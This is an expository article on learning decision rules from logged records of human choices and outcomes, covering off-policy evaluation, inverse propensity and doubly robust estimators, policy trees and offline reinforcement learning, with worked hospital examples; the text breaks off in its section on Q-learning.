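# Learning decision rules from records of human choices and their outcomes

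## Learning from what people chose and what followed

Hospitals, courts and schools keep records of people's decisions. A typical entry includes facts about the case, the action somebody took, and what happened afterwards. For example, a medical entry might list a patient's symptoms, whether a doctor prescribed a drug, and whether the patient recovered. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists use such records to work out a rule for deciding future cases, a task they usually call policy learning.

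Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018), in *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*, give examples of these decisions: which treatment to give a patient, which financial-aid package to offer a student, which tax returns to audit, and which lesson an educational app should offer next. In each case, people respond differently to the same action, so a rule based on individual characteristics can do better than one action for everybody. Testing new rules on live cases is often impractical, since medical guidelines may need scientific review before they change and staff may need retraining each time. Large archives of past decisions, however, already exist.

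### The vocabulary

Logged data are fixed records of cases, actions and outcomes. The analyst cannot go back and try a different action. A policy, or decision rule, maps what is known about a case to the action to take. Examples are "treat everyone" and "treat patients over 60". The behaviour policy is the pattern of choices that produced the logged data. Usually nobody designed it. In a hospital it combines the habits of all the doctors who worked there, and the analyst often has to estimate it from the records. The propensity is the probability that the behaviour policy takes a given action in a given kind of case.

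Evaluating a policy requires the idea of potential outcomes. Before the doctor decides, each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect of treatment on that patient is the difference between them, which nobody can observe because only one of the two occurs. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. His example is a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can observe the child's test score at the end of the year, but not the score the same child would have had after a year of the standard programme.

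Holland's statistical way round the problem is to give up on the individual and ask about averages. Some children took the new programme and others the standard one, and under the right conditions the two groups together show the average effect. Policy value is an average of the same sort. It is the mean outcome if every case were decided by a given policy:

V(π) = E[Y(π(X))]

Here X stands for the facts of the case, π(X) for the action the policy picks, and E for the average over all cases. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) treats doctors' current practice as one more policy with its own value, possibly a poor one, and aims to find a policy with a higher value. Off-policy evaluation means estimating the value of one policy from data that another produced.

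### Two uses of the same record

An analyst with a hospital's records can train a model to predict what the doctor did. This is called imitation, or behaviour cloning, and it doesn't use the outcomes. Alternatively, the analyst can use the outcomes to look for the action that leads to the best result in each kind of case.

Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, writes imitation and outcome-based learning as formulas. Imitation picks the policy closest to the behaviour policy in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Outcome-based learning picks the policy with the highest expected utility for the patient. Utility does not appear in the imitation formula. Weisenthal imagines a medical community that prescribes cholesterol-lowering statins based only on cholesterol levels. A model that imitates those doctors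 will do the same, regardless of the effect on patients' hearts.

Weisenthal still sees some use for imitation, because departing from standard practice can cause its own problems. The two aims can also be combined by maximising expected utility minus a penalty for departing from what other clinicians do. It is hard to know how large the penalty should be.

### Two doctors and a thousand patients

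A hypothetical hospital shows how much the two uses can differ. It has 1,000 patients with the same disease, 500 mild cases and 500 severe. Among mild patients, 90% recover without treatment and 80% with it, because treatment has side effects. Among severe patients, 40% recover without treatment and 60% with it. Doctor A sees 60% of the patients and treats 80% of them. Doctor B sees the rest and treats 20% of them. Neither considers severity when deciding whom to treat, and both see the same mix of mild and severe cases.

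With chance variation left out, the hospital's record looks like this:

| Severity | Action | Patients | Recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Treated | 280 | 224 | 80% |
| Mild | Untreated | 220 | 198 | 90% |
| Severe | Treated | 280 | 168 | 60% |
| Severe | Untreated | 220 | 88 | 40% |

In all, 678 patients recover, so current practice has a value of 67.8%. The propensity of treatment is 56% for both mild and severe patients, so a model that predicts the most common choice will always predict "treat". A hospital that followed the model would have a recovery rate of 70%. Treating only the severe cases would raise it to 75%, the average of 90% and 60%.

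| Policy | Recovery | Agreement with the doctors' actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70% | 56% |
| Treat no one | 65% | 44% |
| Treat only severe cases | 75% | 50% |
| Treat only mild cases | 60% | 50% |

Imitators are usually scored on how accurately they predict people's choices. By that measure, "treat everyone" ranks first, and the best rule (75%) ties with the worst (60%) because both agree with the doctors equally often. Regret is the gap between the best policy in the allowed class and the one chosen. For "treat everyone", it is five points.

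Copying the majority improved on current practice by 2.2 points here, but that was luck. If Doctor A had seen 40% of the patients and Doctor B 60%, the most common choice would have been to leave patients untreated, and copying it would have lowered recovery from 67.2% under current practice to 65%. We can tell from the choices alone which action is more common in each hospital, but not whether following the majority there would raise or lower recovery.

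An average effect is not enough either, because it can hide differences between patients. In this record, treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 points for severe patients and lowers it by 10 points for mild ones. Overall, 70% of treated patients recover and 65% of untreated ones do, and an analyst who looked only at that five-point gain would recommend treating everyone, including the mild patients.

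### Two traditions

The economist W. Bentley MacLeod (2016), in *Viewpoint*, traces the split between imitation and outcome-based learning to opposite views of human choice in two fields. In his account, empirical economists see a link between who gets a treatment and who benefits from it as a problem, because it spoils the comparison between treated and untreated. Researchers in pattern recognition and machine learning welcome the same link, because if people mostly choose well, their choices are good training examples.

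The economist's ideal data set is a randomised trial, where chance decides who gets the treatment, so only the outcomes are informative. The imitator's ideal is a record of a perfect expert's choices. Suppose a single doctor ran the hospital above and treated all the severe patients and none of the mild ones. An imitator would learn the 75% policy straight away, and MacLeod notes that it would need less data than a method that first measures treatment effects. The record would show 60% recovery among the treated and 90% among the untreated, but nobody could learn from it what treatment does, because it would include no untreated severe patients for comparison.

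The two traditions also evaluate rules differently. Researchers in pattern recognition count how often a rule departs from the best choice, while economists measure how much worse the outcome is each time. Policy value is a measure of the second kind. Suppose a drug slightly helps six patients in ten and badly harms the other four. Giving it to everyone is better than giving it to no one by the first measure, but worse by the second.

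Real doctors neither choose at random nor always choose correctly. We can't tell from the record of choices alone how good those choices must be before it is safe to imitate them, which is a strong reason to use outcomes wherever they exist.

### What makes the 75% learnable

The 75% from the first table is the average of the rate for untreated mild patients and the rate for treated severe patients. Relying on that average is sound only under three conditions. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) states them as a single assumption, and Hernán and Robins, in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), call them "often heroic" in studies without randomisation.

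The first assumption is consistency, which means that the recorded outcome is the one the same action would produce under the new policy. It fails when actions recorded under the same name have different effects. A heart transplant by a skilled surgeon, for example, is a different treatment from one by a novice. In the two-doctor hospital, Doctor A gave 480 of the 560 treatments. If A is better at giving the treatment, the 60% recovery rate among severe patients mostly reflects A's skill, and a policy that also has Doctor B treat severe cases will fall short of that rate. The notation is also valid only if one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which is doubtful for infectious disease and in classrooms.

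The second condition is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that no factor missing from the record affected both the choice and the outcome. It holds in the example because neither doctor based the choice on anything related to recovery. It would also hold if they had considered severity, since severity is in the record and the analyst can compare patients who were equally ill. Hernán and Robins describe a case where it fails, in which doctors prefer to give heart transplants to non-smokers and the investigators don't know this. If two patients look equally ill in the record, the one who gets the heart was already more likely to live.

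The third condition is overlap, which means that every action a new policy might take was sometimes taken in similar logged cases. To evaluate the rule "treat only severe cases", the analyst needs records of severe patients who were treated and mild patients who were not. To show that the rule beats the alternatives, the analyst also needs records of untreated severe patients and treated mild ones. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier work that estimates of policy value are biased where overlap fails and erratic where it is weak.

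An analyst can roughly check overlap by counting the patients in each row, but cannot rule out unmeasured confounding from the records. Doing so would require knowing how the treated patients would have fared untreated, which no record contains. Adding more variables makes the assumption of no unmeasured confounding easier to believe but does not test it. In practice, the assumption rests on someone's knowledge of how the doctors in question decide.

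### Why it helps that people differ, and when it misleads

If the hospital had employed only a doctor who treats everyone, its record would show the recovery rates with treatment (80% and 60%) but not the rates without it (90% and 40%). Doctor B, who was reluctant to treat, accounted for 160 of the 220 severe patients who went untreated. Some of them would have recovered with treatment, but their outcomes provide most of the evidence that severe patients need it.

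The same variety can mislead when the doctors see different patients. Suppose Doctor A gets all 500 severe cases and 100 mild ones, Doctor B gets the other 400 mild ones, and each treats at the same rate as before. If the record includes severity, comparing patients of equal severity still gives the four correct recovery rates. Without severity, the record shows only that 66% of treated patients and 79% of untreated patients recover, so the treatment seems to do harm. An analyst who believed this comparison would recommend treating no one, which would give a recovery rate of 65%, although treating everyone would give 70%.

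Doctors may also differ in what they know. If a doctor notices at the bedside that a patient is frail and acts on it, the record contains the choice but not the reason.

MacLeod proposes a method that draws on each tradition. It first predicts treatment from patients' recorded characteristics and uses the prediction to rank how suitable they are for the procedure, assuming that doctors are right on average. It then compares treated and untreated patients of equal rank, where differences in choice should come from doctors' errors. This also requires that patients reach doctors more or less independently of how much they stand to gain. The method works only if doctors respond to the right things. It could not separate mild from severe cases with Doctors A and B, because every patient has a 56% propensity to be treated. All the patients would fall into one group, and the comparison would show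 only the average gain of five points.

Real obstetricians respond to risk, but unevenly. MacLeod reports a study with Janet Currie of 1.1 million births in New Jersey between 1997 and 2004. Doctors whose decisions tracked the mother's recorded risk more closely had better results with both high-risk and low-risk mothers. If the less responsive doctors had been acting on good private information, they should have had the better results. According to the figures the essay quotes, moving doctors from the 25th to the 75th percentile of diagnostic skill would cut Caesarean sections by 11.7% among low-risk women and raise them by 3.8% among high-risk women, which is a milder version of the rule "treat only severe cases".

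The sizes are less certain than the direction. The abstract of *Diagnosing Expertise* (Currie and MacLeod, 2013) gives 15.5% for the lower half of the risk distribution and 5.5% for the upper half. It also describes the overall rate of Caesareans as too low, whereas according to the passage quoted in the later essay, better diagnosis should reduce that rate.

Sometimes the best rule hardly depends on the patient. In a companion study of 658,553 heart-attack patients in Florida, doctors who used invasive procedures more freely had better medical results, even with patients who seemed poor candidates. Some doctors still used these procedures sparingly, particularly with older patients. MacLeod thinks they were weighing something besides the medical effect.

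Four kinds of evidence help show how well rules learned from records work. The first is theory about how close a learned rule can come to the best policy. The second is retrospective studies of records, where unmeasured confounding is a constant concern. The third comes from cases assigned to different decision-makers almost at random, which removes part of that concern. The fourth comes from trials in which people use a learned rule and measure the results.

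What should count as a good result is a separate question. The example above took recovery as the goal and weighted every recovery equally. But patients differ in how much they mind side effects, as Weisenthal says of statins. Their wishes are hard to infer from their own choices or their doctors' choices. Doctors A and B chose differently for the same kinds of patient, and their choices alone don't show whether one of them was mistaken or whether they wanted different things.

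## Valuing and choosing a rule for one-off decisions

In the two-doctor hospital, the value of "treat only severe cases" was the average of two recovery rates in a table. Real records contain dozens of facts about each patient, and hardly any two patients match on all of them, so analysts need formulas that can combine data from patients who differ. The three formulas in common use rely respectively on a model of outcomes, a model of the doctors' choices, and both models. All three still require consistency, no unmeasured confounding and overlap.

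### Three estimates of the same value

Outcome modelling, also called the direct method, starts with a model m(x, a) that predicts the outcome of action a for a case with facts x. The analyst averages its predictions over all n cases, each time for the action that the rule would pick:

V_OM(π) = (1/n) Σ m(Xᵢ, π(Xᵢ))

In the hospital, the four recovery rates can serve as the model, and the estimate for "treat only severe cases" is again 75%. This method uses every patient, so chance affects it relatively little, but its accuracy depends on the model. Suppose the analyst assumes that treatment changes the recovery rate by the same number of points for everyone. In the best-fitting model of that kind, treatment adds five points. The estimates are then 67.5% for "treat only severe cases" and 70% for "treat everyone", which is the wrong order.

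Inverse propensity weighting needs no model of outcomes. It keeps only the patients whose doctor happened to do what the rule would have done, and divides each outcome by the propensity e of that action. Zhou and colleagues write it as:

V_IPW(π) = (1/n) Σ 1{Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} Yᵢ / e(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)

The term 1{…} equals one when the doctor's action Aᵢ matches the rule and zero otherwise. For "treat only severe cases", the matching patients are the 220 untreated mild ones, of whom 198 recovered, and the 280 treated severe ones, of whom 168 recovered. The propensities are 0.44 and 0.56, so the estimate is:

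(198/0.44 + 168/0.56)/1000 = (450 + 300)/1000 = 0.75

Each untreated mild patient counts as about 2.3 patients, so the 220 together represent all 500. This estimate depends on correct propensities. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the doctors treated half of all patients would get 73.2% for this rule and 78.4% for "treat everyone", which again ranks the two in the wrong order.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model's predictions and corrects them with the model's own errors, weighted by the inverse propensities:

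V_DR(π) = (1/n) Σ [ m(Xᵢ, π(Xᵢ)) + 1{Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)) / e(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) ]

The faulty outcome model, with its equal five-point effect, predicts 81.6% recovery for untreated mild patients, or about 179.5 recoveries among the 220, but 198 recovered. For treated severe patients it predicts 53.4%, or about 149.5 recoveries among the 280, but 168 recovered. The prediction is 18.48 recoveries too low in each group. Dividing these shortfalls by the probabilities of the observed choices, 0.44 and 0.56, gives 42 and 33 recoveries, which together are 7.5 percentage points over 1,000 patients. Adding that to the model's estimate of 67.5% gives the correct 75%.

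The estimates for "treat only severe cases" under each kind of mistake are:

| Estimator | Both models right | Outcome model wrong | Propensities wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome modelling | 75% | 67.5% | 75% | 67.5% |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 75% | 75% | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Doubly robust | 75% | 75% | 75% | 74.9% |

The reason is a short piece of algebra. For any one kind of patient, the average error of the doubly robust estimate is the product of two terms:

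(predicted outcome − true average outcome) × (1 − true propensity / assumed propensity)

The first term is zero if the outcome model is right, and the second is zero if the propensities are right. When both are wrong, the error is a product of two fractions and is usually smaller than either method's own error. In the last column of the table, the estimate is about one point too low for mild patients and 0.8 points too high for severe ones, and these errors partly cancel.

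Double robustness does not protect against unmeasured confounding. If severity is missing from the record and Doctor A sees all the severe cases, both models omit severity. The estimated value of "treat everyone" is then 66%, but the true value is 70%.

### When few logged cases match the rule

Dividing by a small propensity gives a few patients a large influence on the estimate. Suppose the doctors had left only 2% of mild patients untreated. The estimate for "treat only severe cases" would then depend on ten untreated mild patients, each with a weight of 50. On average, nine of them would recover. If only eight did, the rule's estimated value would fall by five points, erasing its advantage over "treat everyone".

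Effective sample size is a quick measure of this problem. It is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise estimate:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Here wᵢ is the weight on case i, which is zero if the case doesn't match the rule. In the original hospital, "treat only severe cases" has an effective sample size of 493 out of 1,000. When 2% of mild patients are untreated, it drops to 39. The measure depends only on the weights, not on how much outcomes vary, so it is useful as a warning but doesn't replace a standard error.

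Analysts can limit the effect of large weights in several ways. The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which introduces a small bias and usually reduces the variance. Aouali's doctoral thesis, *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), studies a smoother method that raises the propensity to a power α between zero and one before dividing by it. With α = 0.5, a propensity of 0.02 gives a weight of about 7 instead of 50. This biases the estimate against rules that choose rarely taken actions, because their successes count for less than they should.

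The doubly robust estimator uses the same weights, but applies them to the outcome model's errors instead of to whole outcomes. If the model predicts well, those errors are small and weighting them adds less noise to the estimate. If no logged case includes the action, there are no errors to correct and the estimate relies entirely on the model's extrapolation.

### From valuing rules to choosing one

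Once an analyst can value any rule, the natural way to choose is to value every rule on a list and pick the one with the highest value. In the hospital, the analyst would choose "treat only severe cases" from the four rules based on severity. Economists call this procedure empirical welfare maximisation, and Kitagawa and Tetenov analysed it in 2018 for rules valued by inverse propensity weighting.

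The list of candidate rules, or policy class, is usually infinite but restricted. *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2018) gives practical reasons for restricting it: a budget may limit how many people can get the treatment, fairness may rule out using some characteristics, and emergency staff may need a rule they can apply in the field. There is also a statistical reason, which is that a class containing every conceivable rule includes one that perfectly fits the chance patterns in the record.

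According to Athey and Wager, Kitagawa and Tetenov's main insight is that choosing a good rule can be easier than measuring treatment effects. The analyst only has to rank the rules in the class correctly, or nearly so. This doesn't require an accurate estimate of the effect for every kind of patient, because each rule's value is an average over many patients.

Their strongest guarantee applies when the analyst knows the propensities, as in a randomised trial. Propensities are rarely known for hospital records, and errors in estimating them carry over into the weighted estimate. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the errors of all the fitted models shrink in proportion to n^(−1/4). Sixteen times as much data then only halves the upper bound on the regret of a rule chosen by inverse propensity weighting, but cuts the bound to a quarter if the rule is chosen with doubly robust estimates.

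### Athey and Wager's method

Athey and Wager replace the weighted outcomes with doubly robust scores. For a yes-or-no treatment, their method has three steps.

1. Estimate the propensities and the outcome model by cross-fitting. The analyst divides the record into, say, ten parts and makes the predictions for each part with models fitted to the other nine. No patient's own outcome then influences the predictions for that patient.
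2. Compute a score for every patient. Here e is the propensity of treatment, and Wᵢ is 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one:

   Γᵢ = m(Xᵢ, 1) − m(Xᵢ, 0) + (Wᵢ − e(Xᵢ)) / [e(Xᵢ)(1 − e(Xᵢ))] × (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ, Wᵢ))

3. Choose the rule in the class that maximises the average of (2π(Xᵢ) − 1)Γᵢ. This adds the scores of the patients the rule would treat and subtracts the scores of the others.

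The third step amounts to a weighted classification problem. Each patient gets the label "treat" if the score is positive and "don't treat" if it is negative, and the size of the score is the cost of getting that label wrong. The 500 severe patients in the hospital have these scores:

| Severe patients | Number | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 168 | 0.91 | Treat |
| Treated, did not recover | 112 | −0.87 | Don't treat |
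| Untreated, recovered | 88 | −1.16 | Don't treat |
| Untreated, did not recover | 132 | 1.11 | Treat |

The "treat" labels have a total weight of 300 and the "don't treat" labels 200, so a rule that must make the same decision for all severe patients will treat them. The average score is 0.2, which matches the true 20-point effect. For mild patients the totals are about 100 and 150, so the rule does not treat them.

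One person's score means very little on its own. A score of 1.11 can't be anyone's treatment effect, since the most a treatment can do is turn a failure to recover into a recovery, an effect of 1. *Policy Learning I*, an online tutorial on these methods, warns against treating each person whose own score is positive. In the table, that rule would treat the people who recovered with treatment and those who failed to recover without it. It depends on already knowing the outcomes, so it cannot guide a decision about a new patient.

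Athey and Wager consider only rules that are shallow decision trees. A tree of depth one has a single question, such as whether the patient is over 60, and gives one decision for each answer. A tree of depth two adds a follow-up question and sorts people into up to four groups. Anyone can read such a policy tree and see whom it leaves out. The best tree is hard to find with ordinary tree-fitting software, which chooses one split at a time and can miss the best combination. Athey and Wager's guarantee covers only trees that are optimal or very close to it.

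The scores and the rule can use different variables. A hospital may need to adjust for race or sex to estimate treatment effects accurately, but not want its rule to depend on either. Athey and Wager include such variables in the models in step 1 and leave them out of the tree in step 3.

### How much the chosen rule can lose

The guarantee is a limit on regret. For large n, and leaving out a factor that is nearly always one, the published version of Athey and Wager's theorem is:

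expected regret ≤ 60 √( S* × VC(Π) / n )

S* is the variance of the scores under the best rule in the class, with each score's sign reversed where that rule withholds treatment. It is larger when outcomes are noisy or propensities are close to zero or one. VC(Π), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how rich the class is by the largest number of cases for which its rules can produce every possible pattern of decisions. It is two for rules based only on whether a case is mild or severe, and p + 1 for rules that compare a weighted sum of p characteristics with a threshold. For trees of depth L, it grows roughly like 2^L × log p.

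Quadrupling the number of records therefore halves the limit, while each extra level of a tree raises it by about 40%. Some classes of rules that seem simple are too rich for any guarantee of this kind. Athey and Wager give the example of all rules that treat a person when one characteristic exceeds some increasing function of another, a class with infinite dimension.

The constant of 60 makes the limit useless for forecasting regret at a single hospital. With 1,000 patients, the limit in the two-doctor example is about 230 percentage points, although the worst of the four rules has a regret of only 15. Reducing the limit to five points would take about two million patients. Yet an analyst with 1,000 such patients would pick the right rule more than 99 times in 100, because the treatment effects are large compared with chance variation. The theorem is useful for showing how regret shrinks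 with more data and grows with richer classes of rules. Kitagawa and Tetenov's guarantee has the advantage of holding at any sample size, but it depends on the smallest propensity in the population, so a few unusual patients can inflate its limit.

Athey and Wager also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest problems, where treatment effects are about as small as the noise in the estimates. Their lower limit on regret has the same form, with 0.33 in place of 60. When effects are much larger, regret can fall faster because it soon becomes clear whom to treat.

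Like the three estimators, the theorem needs consistency and no unmeasured confounding, although an instrument, a source of near-random variation in who gets treated, can make up for confounding. It also assumes the following:

- Overlap holds with some margin, so that propensities stay clear of zero and one.
- The mean-squared errors of the two fitted models, multiplied together, shrink faster than 1/n. One model may learn slowly if the other learns quickly.
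- The logged cases are independent draws from the population in which the rule will operate.

Regret measures how far the chosen rule falls short of the best rule in its class, so it ignores better rules outside the class. If the hospital allows only "treat everyone" and "treat no one", an analyst can reach zero regret with a 70% recovery rate, even though a rule based on severity could have reached 75%.

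### Why the winning rule looks better than it is

Suppose an analyst compares 100 rules that are all truly worth 70%, and each estimate has an independent standard error of two points. The highest estimate will on average be about 75%. The analyst who picks that rule is picking the largest overestimate, and will report a five-point gain that does not exist. Rules in a real class overlap, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller, but it is always upward, and doubly robust scores don't prevent it.

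The simplest remedy is to choose the rule on one part of the record and estimate its value on another. *Policy Learning I* does this with 1,000 simulated people, half of them held out. Treatment helps those whose second characteristic is above 0.5 and harms the rest. The learned tree splits first on an irrelevant fourth characteristic, then on the second at 0.51 in one branch and 0.46 in the other, which is close to the ideal rule. Its estimated value on the held-out half is 0.157, with a standard error of 0.013. Yet the formula that generated the data implies that no rule can be worth more than 0.125. A different rule tested on the same people had an estimated value of 0.156, so the held-out half probably gave high estimates by chance. Holding out data removes the bias from selecting the rule but not the error due to chance, so the standard error matters as much as the estimate.

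Cross-validation wastes less data than a single split. The analyst splits the record several times, each time learning a rule on most of the cases and estimating its value on the rest, until every case has been used for testing. Each round may produce a different tree, so the average describes the learning procedure rather than any one rule.

Athey and Wager tested their method this way on GAIN, a Californian welfare-to-work programme that offered education and help with job searches. Researchers had randomised entry separately in each county. Athey and Wager pooled 19,170 people from four counties and withheld the county from the analysis. The counties differed both in the share of people treated (50% to 86%) and in the incomes of the untreated, so the pooled data were confounded, but the correct effect could still be estimated from the true county propensities. A plain comparison of the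 treated and untreated gave an effect of $208 a quarter. The doubly robust estimate was $141, close to the $146 that they obtained with the true propensities.

They then set the cost of treatment at $140 a quarter, so that only good targeting could produce a gain, and compared five ways of learning a rule by ten-fold cross-validation. The first method in the table treats anyone whose predicted effect exceeds the cost:

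| Method | Gain, estimated propensities | Gain, true propensities |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted effect above cost | $77 | $63 |
| Inverse propensity weighting, depth 1 | $65 | $48 |
| Inverse propensity weighting, depth 2 | $43 | $29 |
| Doubly robust, depth 1 | $68 | $50 |
| Doubly robust, depth 2 | $91 | $80 |

Under Athey and Wager's formula, each of these figures is the difference in value between a rule and its exact opposite. That is twice the gain over assigning each person by coin toss, although they label the figures improvements over random assignment. Using estimated instead of true propensities ranked the methods in the same order but raised every rule's figure by $11 to $18. The standard errors are $26 to $28, so the deeper doubly robust tree's lead is only suggestive. The simple tree did about as well as the unrestricted method, which is encouraging for anyone who needs a rule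 that staff can follow.

Another remedy is to choose among rules differently. The analyst can penalise rules that are complicated or that depart far from the logged choices, or can penalise uncertainty directly by using a lower confidence bound. If one rule has an estimated value of 76% with a standard error of four points, and another 74% with a standard error of one, subtracting two standard errors leaves 68% and 72%, so the analyst picks the second. Aouali builds an objective of this type from the smoothed weights, subtracting penalties for distance from the behaviour policy, the bias from smoothing and the remaining variance. The analyst can compute all these penalties from the record.

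This kind of caution is a choice about risk, and it makes sense for a hospital that wants protection against a bad result in its own case. Aouali also considers an analyst who has a trustworthy prior belief about how actions perform and cares about the average result across the possibilities that belief allows. The best policy for that analyst is the one with the highest expected outcome, and penalising uncertainty can make the results worse.

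### Several actions, and a million

Athey and Wager's score is a difference between treating and not treating, so it has no direct counterpart when a doctor can choose among five drugs. Zhou and colleagues instead give every patient a score for each action. Each score is the outcome model's prediction for that action, plus the weighted correction if the patient actually received it. The analyst picks the rule whose chosen actions have the highest average score.

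Their upper limit on regret also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Since the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension applies to yes-or-no decisions, they measure the richness of a class by how many rules are needed for every rule in the class to disagree with at least one of them on only a few cases. They also provide two ways to find the exact best tree. One uses commercial optimisation software and works only at a limited scale. The other, a custom search, handles larger records, especially if the analyst limits the points at which the tree may split.

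Overlap gets harder to satisfy with every added action. With ten drugs, at least one has a propensity of 10% or less for any given patient. With a million products, most actions will hardly ever appear in the record for a given type of customer.

Aouali's thesis deals with action sets of that size, mainly for recommendation and advertising. One of its methods shares information between similar actions, so that a record of one product helps predict the response to another. Aouali also argues that with very many actions, better estimates of policy value may not lead to better policies. Objectives built from inverse propensity weights have long flat stretches and many local peaks, where the usual step-by-step optimisation gets stuck.

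Aouali's alternative gives up on estimating policy value and maximises a weighted log-likelihood:

(1/n) Σ g(Rᵢ, e(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)) log π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)

R is the reward and g is a positive weight that the designer chooses. For a standard family of policies, every local maximum of this objective is also a global maximum. The objective did better than more elaborate value estimators on data sets with up to a million actions.

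If g is constant, the formula is ordinary imitation. With other choices of g, the policy still imitates the record but gives more weight to decisions that turned out well. In the two-doctor hospital, weighting by recovery alone gives the wrong answer for mild patients, because 224 recovered with treatment and only 198 without it. Dividing by the propensities changes these numbers to 400 and 450, which makes "don't treat" the more probable action. For severe patients the corresponding figures are 300 with treatment and 200 without, so always taking the more probable action gives the 75% rule. The method needs both the outcomes and the propensities here, although it never estimates a value.

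### An application to tutoring records

Tutoring software keeps large logs of which exercise each student got and whether the answer was correct. *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data* (Girard, Minn and colleagues, 2026) uses four such data sets to learn how difficult the next exercise should be. The largest, from the French digital-skills platform Pix, has 100,000 students and almost three million answers. Difficulty is continuous, so the policy picks a range of difficulty for each ability level instead of one exercise from a list. The reward for a correct answer increases with difficulty, and the reward for a wrong answer is zero.

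Policies were learned from data on 80% of the students and valued on the rest. By the self-normalised estimate, the best learned policies improved on the logged practice by 39% on Pix, 22% to 24% on two other data sets, and about 7% on the fourth, Assistments2009. The software used for Assistments2009 had assigned everybody a narrow range of difficulties, which left little evidence about alternatives.

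The estimators also disagreed widely on Assistments2009 about the policy that would be best if the outcome model were right. Its estimated value was 21% above current practice with outcome modelling, 16% below with the self-normalised estimator, and slightly below with the doubly robust estimator. Girard and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the outcome model, which predicted gains from harder exercises that the logged answers don't support.

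On a second data set, Assistments2015, a policy trained to maximise the inverse-propensity estimate scored 1.27 by that measure on held-out students but only 1.08 after self-normalisation. The ratio of the two scores implies an average weight of about 1.18, which should be close to one, so part of the apparent gain came from the weights rather than from better answers.

The results are promising as a test of the estimators but are weak evidence about teaching. Girard and colleagues estimated each student's ability from the student's whole record, including answers given after the decision, which software would not have when making it. They also had to drop the first round of Pix because every student got the same exercise, so there was no overlap. Their reward measures success at a suitable level of difficulty, not what students learned. It also treats each exercise as a separate decision,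 although exercises are meant to change what the student can do next.

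## Learning rules for sequences of decisions

Many decisions, like the choice of exercises in tutoring, come in sequences in which every choice changes the case. A doctor may adjust a dose every few hours, and a treatment that achieves little by itself may be the best preparation for a later one. Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy for such sequences from logged data alone. Medical statisticians call such a policy a dynamic treatment regime.

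### The value of an action

At each step the case is in a state s, the facts known at that moment. The decision-maker takes an action a and receives a reward r, a number measuring how good the immediate result is. The case then moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend on s and a. The horizon H is the number of decisions in the sequence. A discount factor γ, between zero and one, can give later rewards less weight.

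The action-value function Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q^π(s′, π(s′))]

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of continuing with π from the next state. For the best possible policy, the continuation is the best action available:

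Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

The best policy takes the action with the highest Q* in each state. A one-off decision has no next state, so Q is the average outcome of each action, which the outcome model m(x, a) estimates.

### Combining two doctors' practice

Suppose a disease needs two treatment steps. The right first step leaves a patient stable 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%. The right second step then cures 90% of stable and 50% of unstable patients, and the wrong one 60% and 20%. Doctor 1 always gets the first step right and the second wrong. Doctor 2 does the reverse. Their cure rates are:

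- Doctor 1: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%
- Doctor 2: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%

If each treats 100 patients, and chance variation is left out, the record of second steps is:

| State after first step | Second step | Patients | Cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Right | 20 | 18 |
| Stable | Wrong | 80 | 48 |
| Unstable | Right | 80 | 40 |
| Unstable | Wrong | 20 | 4 |

The Bellman equation gives values backwards from the last step. With a reward of one for a cure and no discounting, the best second-step values are 0.9 for stable patients and 0.5 for unstable ones. The right first step is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and the wrong one 0.58. Taking the right action at both steps cures 82% of patients. No patient in the record had that course of treatment, but the method can find it by combining steps from different patients' records, which researchers call stitching.

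Simpler ways of using the outcomes do not find it. The cure rate was 52% for patients who got the right first step and 58% for the others, so an analyst who compared cure rates by first step would choose the wrong one. Copying the most common choices among the 110 cured patients gives a policy that cures only 52% of patients, because it takes the wrong first step, then the wrong second step for stable patients and the right one for unstable patients.

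### What the combination depends on

The state must capture everything about the past that affects what happens next. In the example, the 90% cure rate for stable patients comes from 20 people who became stable despite the wrong first step. They may have been unusually robust. If the right second step cured only 70% of the patients stabilised by the right first step, the combined course would cure 66%, and no one could tell the difference from the record.

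Time is easy to leave out of the state. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) points out that most medical models use fixed intervals between decisions, while doctors measure and treat at irregular times. The same drug given in the same state can have different results after two hours than after twelve. Patients with identical measurements can also respond differently, which a single policy for everybody cannot account for.

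Overlap, consistency and the absence of unmeasured confounding must hold at every step. For overlap, the record must include some stable patients and some unstable patients who got the right second step, but it doesn't have to include anyone who followed the whole combined course. If Doctor 2's first step had never stabilised anybody, the record would contain no evidence about the right second step for stable patients, and most of the combined course's estimated value would be guesswork.

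### Why plain Q-learning fails on fixed data

Q-learning estimates Q* from recorded steps. For each step, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The maximum covers every possible next action, including those that doctors rarely or never tried, and it tends to pick whichever action has the most overestimated value.
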